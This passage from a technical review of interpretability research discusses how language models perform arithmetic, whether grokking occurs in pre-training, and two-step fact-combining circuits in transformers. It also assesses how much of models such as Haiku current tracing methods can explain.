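Some of the disagreement comes from looking at different levels. Kantamneni and Tegmark began with how a model stores numbers, while Nikankin and colleagues began with what individual neurons respond to. A neuron that responds to even numbers follows a wave with period 2, and one that responds to a range of answers could be combining a long wave with a straight line. Ameisen and colleagues report that some of their important features resemble the neurons that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted with waves.

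A bag of rules can still be an algorithm. The modulo 113 network also adds up contributions from separate groups of neurons, and none of its five frequencies clearly separates the right answer on its own. We call it an algorithm because one short formula describes all the groups and shows why the right answer always gets the highest total. The language models' rules have no comparable formula that explains when their combined contributions will be enough to produce the right answer.

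Ameisen and colleagues also found features for answers that start with particular digits, such as 95, and could not describe these features with waves. The formula that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted to each neuron is very flexible, with 27 adjustable numbers, but they still lost about a quarter of the performance when they used it.

The evidence best fits a mixture in which language models store numbers partly as waves, and many specialised neurons use those waves, along with other information, to narrow down the answer. A good test would be to predict from a single description which sums a model gets wrong. GPT-J got about 1,950 of 10,000 sums wrong, which provides enough errors for such a test.

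These studies provide little evidence about whether pressure toward simplicity made the arithmetic readable, because they were not designed to compare models trained with different penalties. Nikankin and colleagues suspect that models may settle on simple rules early and then reinforce them. They leave open whether a penalty could prevent this.

### Looking for grokking in pre-training

If language models switched from memorised sums to an algorithm, the switch might be visible in copies saved during training. Nikankin and colleagues examined copies of Pythia-6.9B saved every 10,000 steps, from step 23,000 to step 143,000. The final set of rules developed gradually. In each copy, the neurons that survived to the end already accounted for most of the rules' effect, 79% on average. Deleting 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero in every copy.

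This is evidence against a late switch like the one in the modulo 113 network. It doesn't rule out an earlier switch, because the copy from step 23,000 was the first that was good at arithmetic.

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, argue that grokking occurs in large models, but at different times for different material. They studied ten copies of OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter model, saved at regular intervals during training. Each layer of this mixture-of-experts model contains many blocks of neurons, called experts, and sends each piece of text through only a few of them.

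The researchers counted a training text as memorised once the model's loss on it became and stayed low. They then compared groups of memorised texts with benchmark questions on similar subjects in mathematics, code, common sense and specialised knowledge. Performance on the questions improved after the loss on the matching texts had levelled off, and the delay before this improvement tended to be longer for texts that took longer to memorise.

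The comparison is less direct than it sounds. Li and colleagues grouped the benchmark questions by when the model began to answer them consistently correctly, so each group's accuracy had to jump at about that point. Whether the jump counts as delayed depends on which texts they paired with which questions. A low loss also doesn't necessarily indicate memorisation. The model is trained on most texts only about once, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that its loss on a text may be low before it has been trained on that text, which might have counted as generalisation in earlier work on grokking.

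Their other evidence is the routes that texts take through the experts. After the loss levelled off, similar texts followed increasingly similar routes, and each text's route became smoother from layer to layer. The difference between routes correlated with benchmark accuracy at −0.93 to −0.98, depending on the subject. But there were at most ten saved copies of the model to compare, and any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate strongly. The routes also don't show what the experts calculate, so even if this is grokking, it has not produced a readable algorithm.

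### Reasoning in two steps

Grokking is much clearer when researchers control all the facts a model sees. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer transformer on invented facts of the same form as "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964". They also trained it on some combinations of these facts, such as "Barack's wife was born in 1964", and tested it on combinations it had not seen.

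The transformer fitted its training facts in about 14,000 steps, but at that point it was right on at most 9.2% of the unseen combinations. After roughly 50 times as many steps, it was right on nearly all of them. The delay depended on the ratio of combined facts to single facts. With 18 combined facts per single fact, the model reached 96.7% accuracy on unseen combinations before it had finished fitting the training set. Increasing the number of facts at a fixed ratio did not have this effect.

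Varma and colleagues' efficiency account explains this well. With 38,000 single facts and nine times as many combined ones, a model that memorises everything must store 380,000 facts, while one that derives the combined facts in two steps needs at most two copies of the single facts, or 76,000 in total. Stronger weight decay also made the transformer grok sooner, as the account predicts.

Wang and colleagues looked for the two steps by using the logit lens and swapping internal values between runs. They found that the lower layers retrieve the linking name, Michelle in this example, and hold it at layer 5, and that the upper layers use it to retrieve the answer. During grokking, the name at layer 5 gained much more influence on the answer.

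This circuit is much less detailed than the one in the modulo 113 network. It specifies which information is present at which word in layers 0, 5 and 8, but not which neurons store a fact or how the layers look it up. Researchers have tested an outline of the algorithm, but they have not matched it to the weights by the standards used for modular addition.

Even so, the outline explains why the transformer never learned to combine facts that it had seen only on their own, even after 2 million training steps. The second step of the reasoning needs a copy of the fact in the upper layers, and training puts one there only if the fact has appeared as the second half of some combination. When the task was to compare two people's ages or other attributes, the model could look up both facts in the same layers, and it succeeded on facts it had seen only on their own.

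Later work found that this circuit can form without grokking. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used transformers that apply the same weights repeatedly, so that a stored fact is available at both reasoning steps. These models learned to combine facts they had seen only on their own, but their performance took about a million training steps to stabilise. When the researchers added training examples that used those facts in both positions, the model reached that point within 300,000 training steps, and all its correct answers still passed through the linking name.

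A third model had extra examples only for the second position. Its accuracy curve looked like grokking, but the linking name did not appear in the middle layers when it answered. He and colleagues call this "fake grokking". The logit lens might have failed to detect the name, because it only detects information stored in the directions that the output weights use. But the model also failed to combine newly learned facts with old ones, which suggests that it did work differently.

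Even the models with the expected circuit had trouble using new facts in the second step, though they could use them in the first almost immediately. The circuit was real and partly readable, but it was not a general rule for combining any two facts.

Similar steps occur in Haiku, a model trained on ordinary text. Lindsey and colleagues asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found features for Texas between those for Dallas and Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, Haiku answered Sacramento. They also found a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step circuit had not replaced the shortcut, although the usual account of grokking might lead us to expect that it would.

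### Why small networks are a poor guide

The modulo 113 network was trained on the same examples thousands of times, so weight decay had time to reshape the solution after the network had fitted them. A language model is trained on most of its text only about once, so new examples keep changing the weights throughout training. Even small networks don't grok when they have plenty of data, so the lack of a single sudden change in language models is unsurprising and doesn't show whether their solutions are simple.

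A language model also has to use the same weights for many skills, and superposition can make each skill harder to isolate. Sharing can also help researchers interpret the model, as with the digit feature that Haiku uses for both sums and citations, but a researcher who studies only sums will have an incomplete idea of what the feature does.

The weight norm is also harder to interpret in language models because most of them have normalisation layers. A falling norm would not by itself show that the model was moving to a simpler algorithm.

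The greatest difficulty in interpreting a language model may be knowing what to look for. In modular addition, the symmetry of the task suggests looking for waves. In ordinary addition, the decimal system suggests periods of 2, 5 and 10, and in the question about Dallas, it is easy to guess that Texas might be the middle step. But most of what a language model does has no known exact answer, and often no agreed list of steps.

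How a model reads numbers can affect the mechanisms it uses for arithmetic. The models in these arithmetic studies treat small whole numbers as single symbols. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that Gemma-2-9B, which reads each digit separately, must also have some way to combine the digits. Nikankin and colleagues warn that their conclusions may not apply to models that read digits separately.

### How much can people trace?

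Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic replaced all the neuron layers in an 18-layer test model with a more readable imitation. On ordinary text, the modified model's most likely next word, or piece of a word, matched the original's in 50% of cases. They tested only cases in which the original was right but less than 80% confident, so the figure leaves out the easiest predictions.

The imitation of Haiku reproduced the neuron layers' outputs with a normalised error of 21.7%, using an average of 235 active features per token. Adding correction terms for a particular prompt makes the final output match exactly, but these terms are unexplained. The method also takes the original model's attention patterns as given, so it can trace what information moves between tokens but can't explain why it moves.

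Two models can produce the same output through different mechanisms, so the researchers also changed features in both the corrected imitation and the original and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had an average cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences grew considerably over later layers.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from those successes, and even there they say they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. These results date from March 2025 and concern a model released in October 2024, so they don't show how readable the much stronger models of late 2026 are.

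Coverage was even lower when Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tried to explain individual weights in Pythia-70m, although that model is about a hundredth the size of the models in the arithmetic studies.
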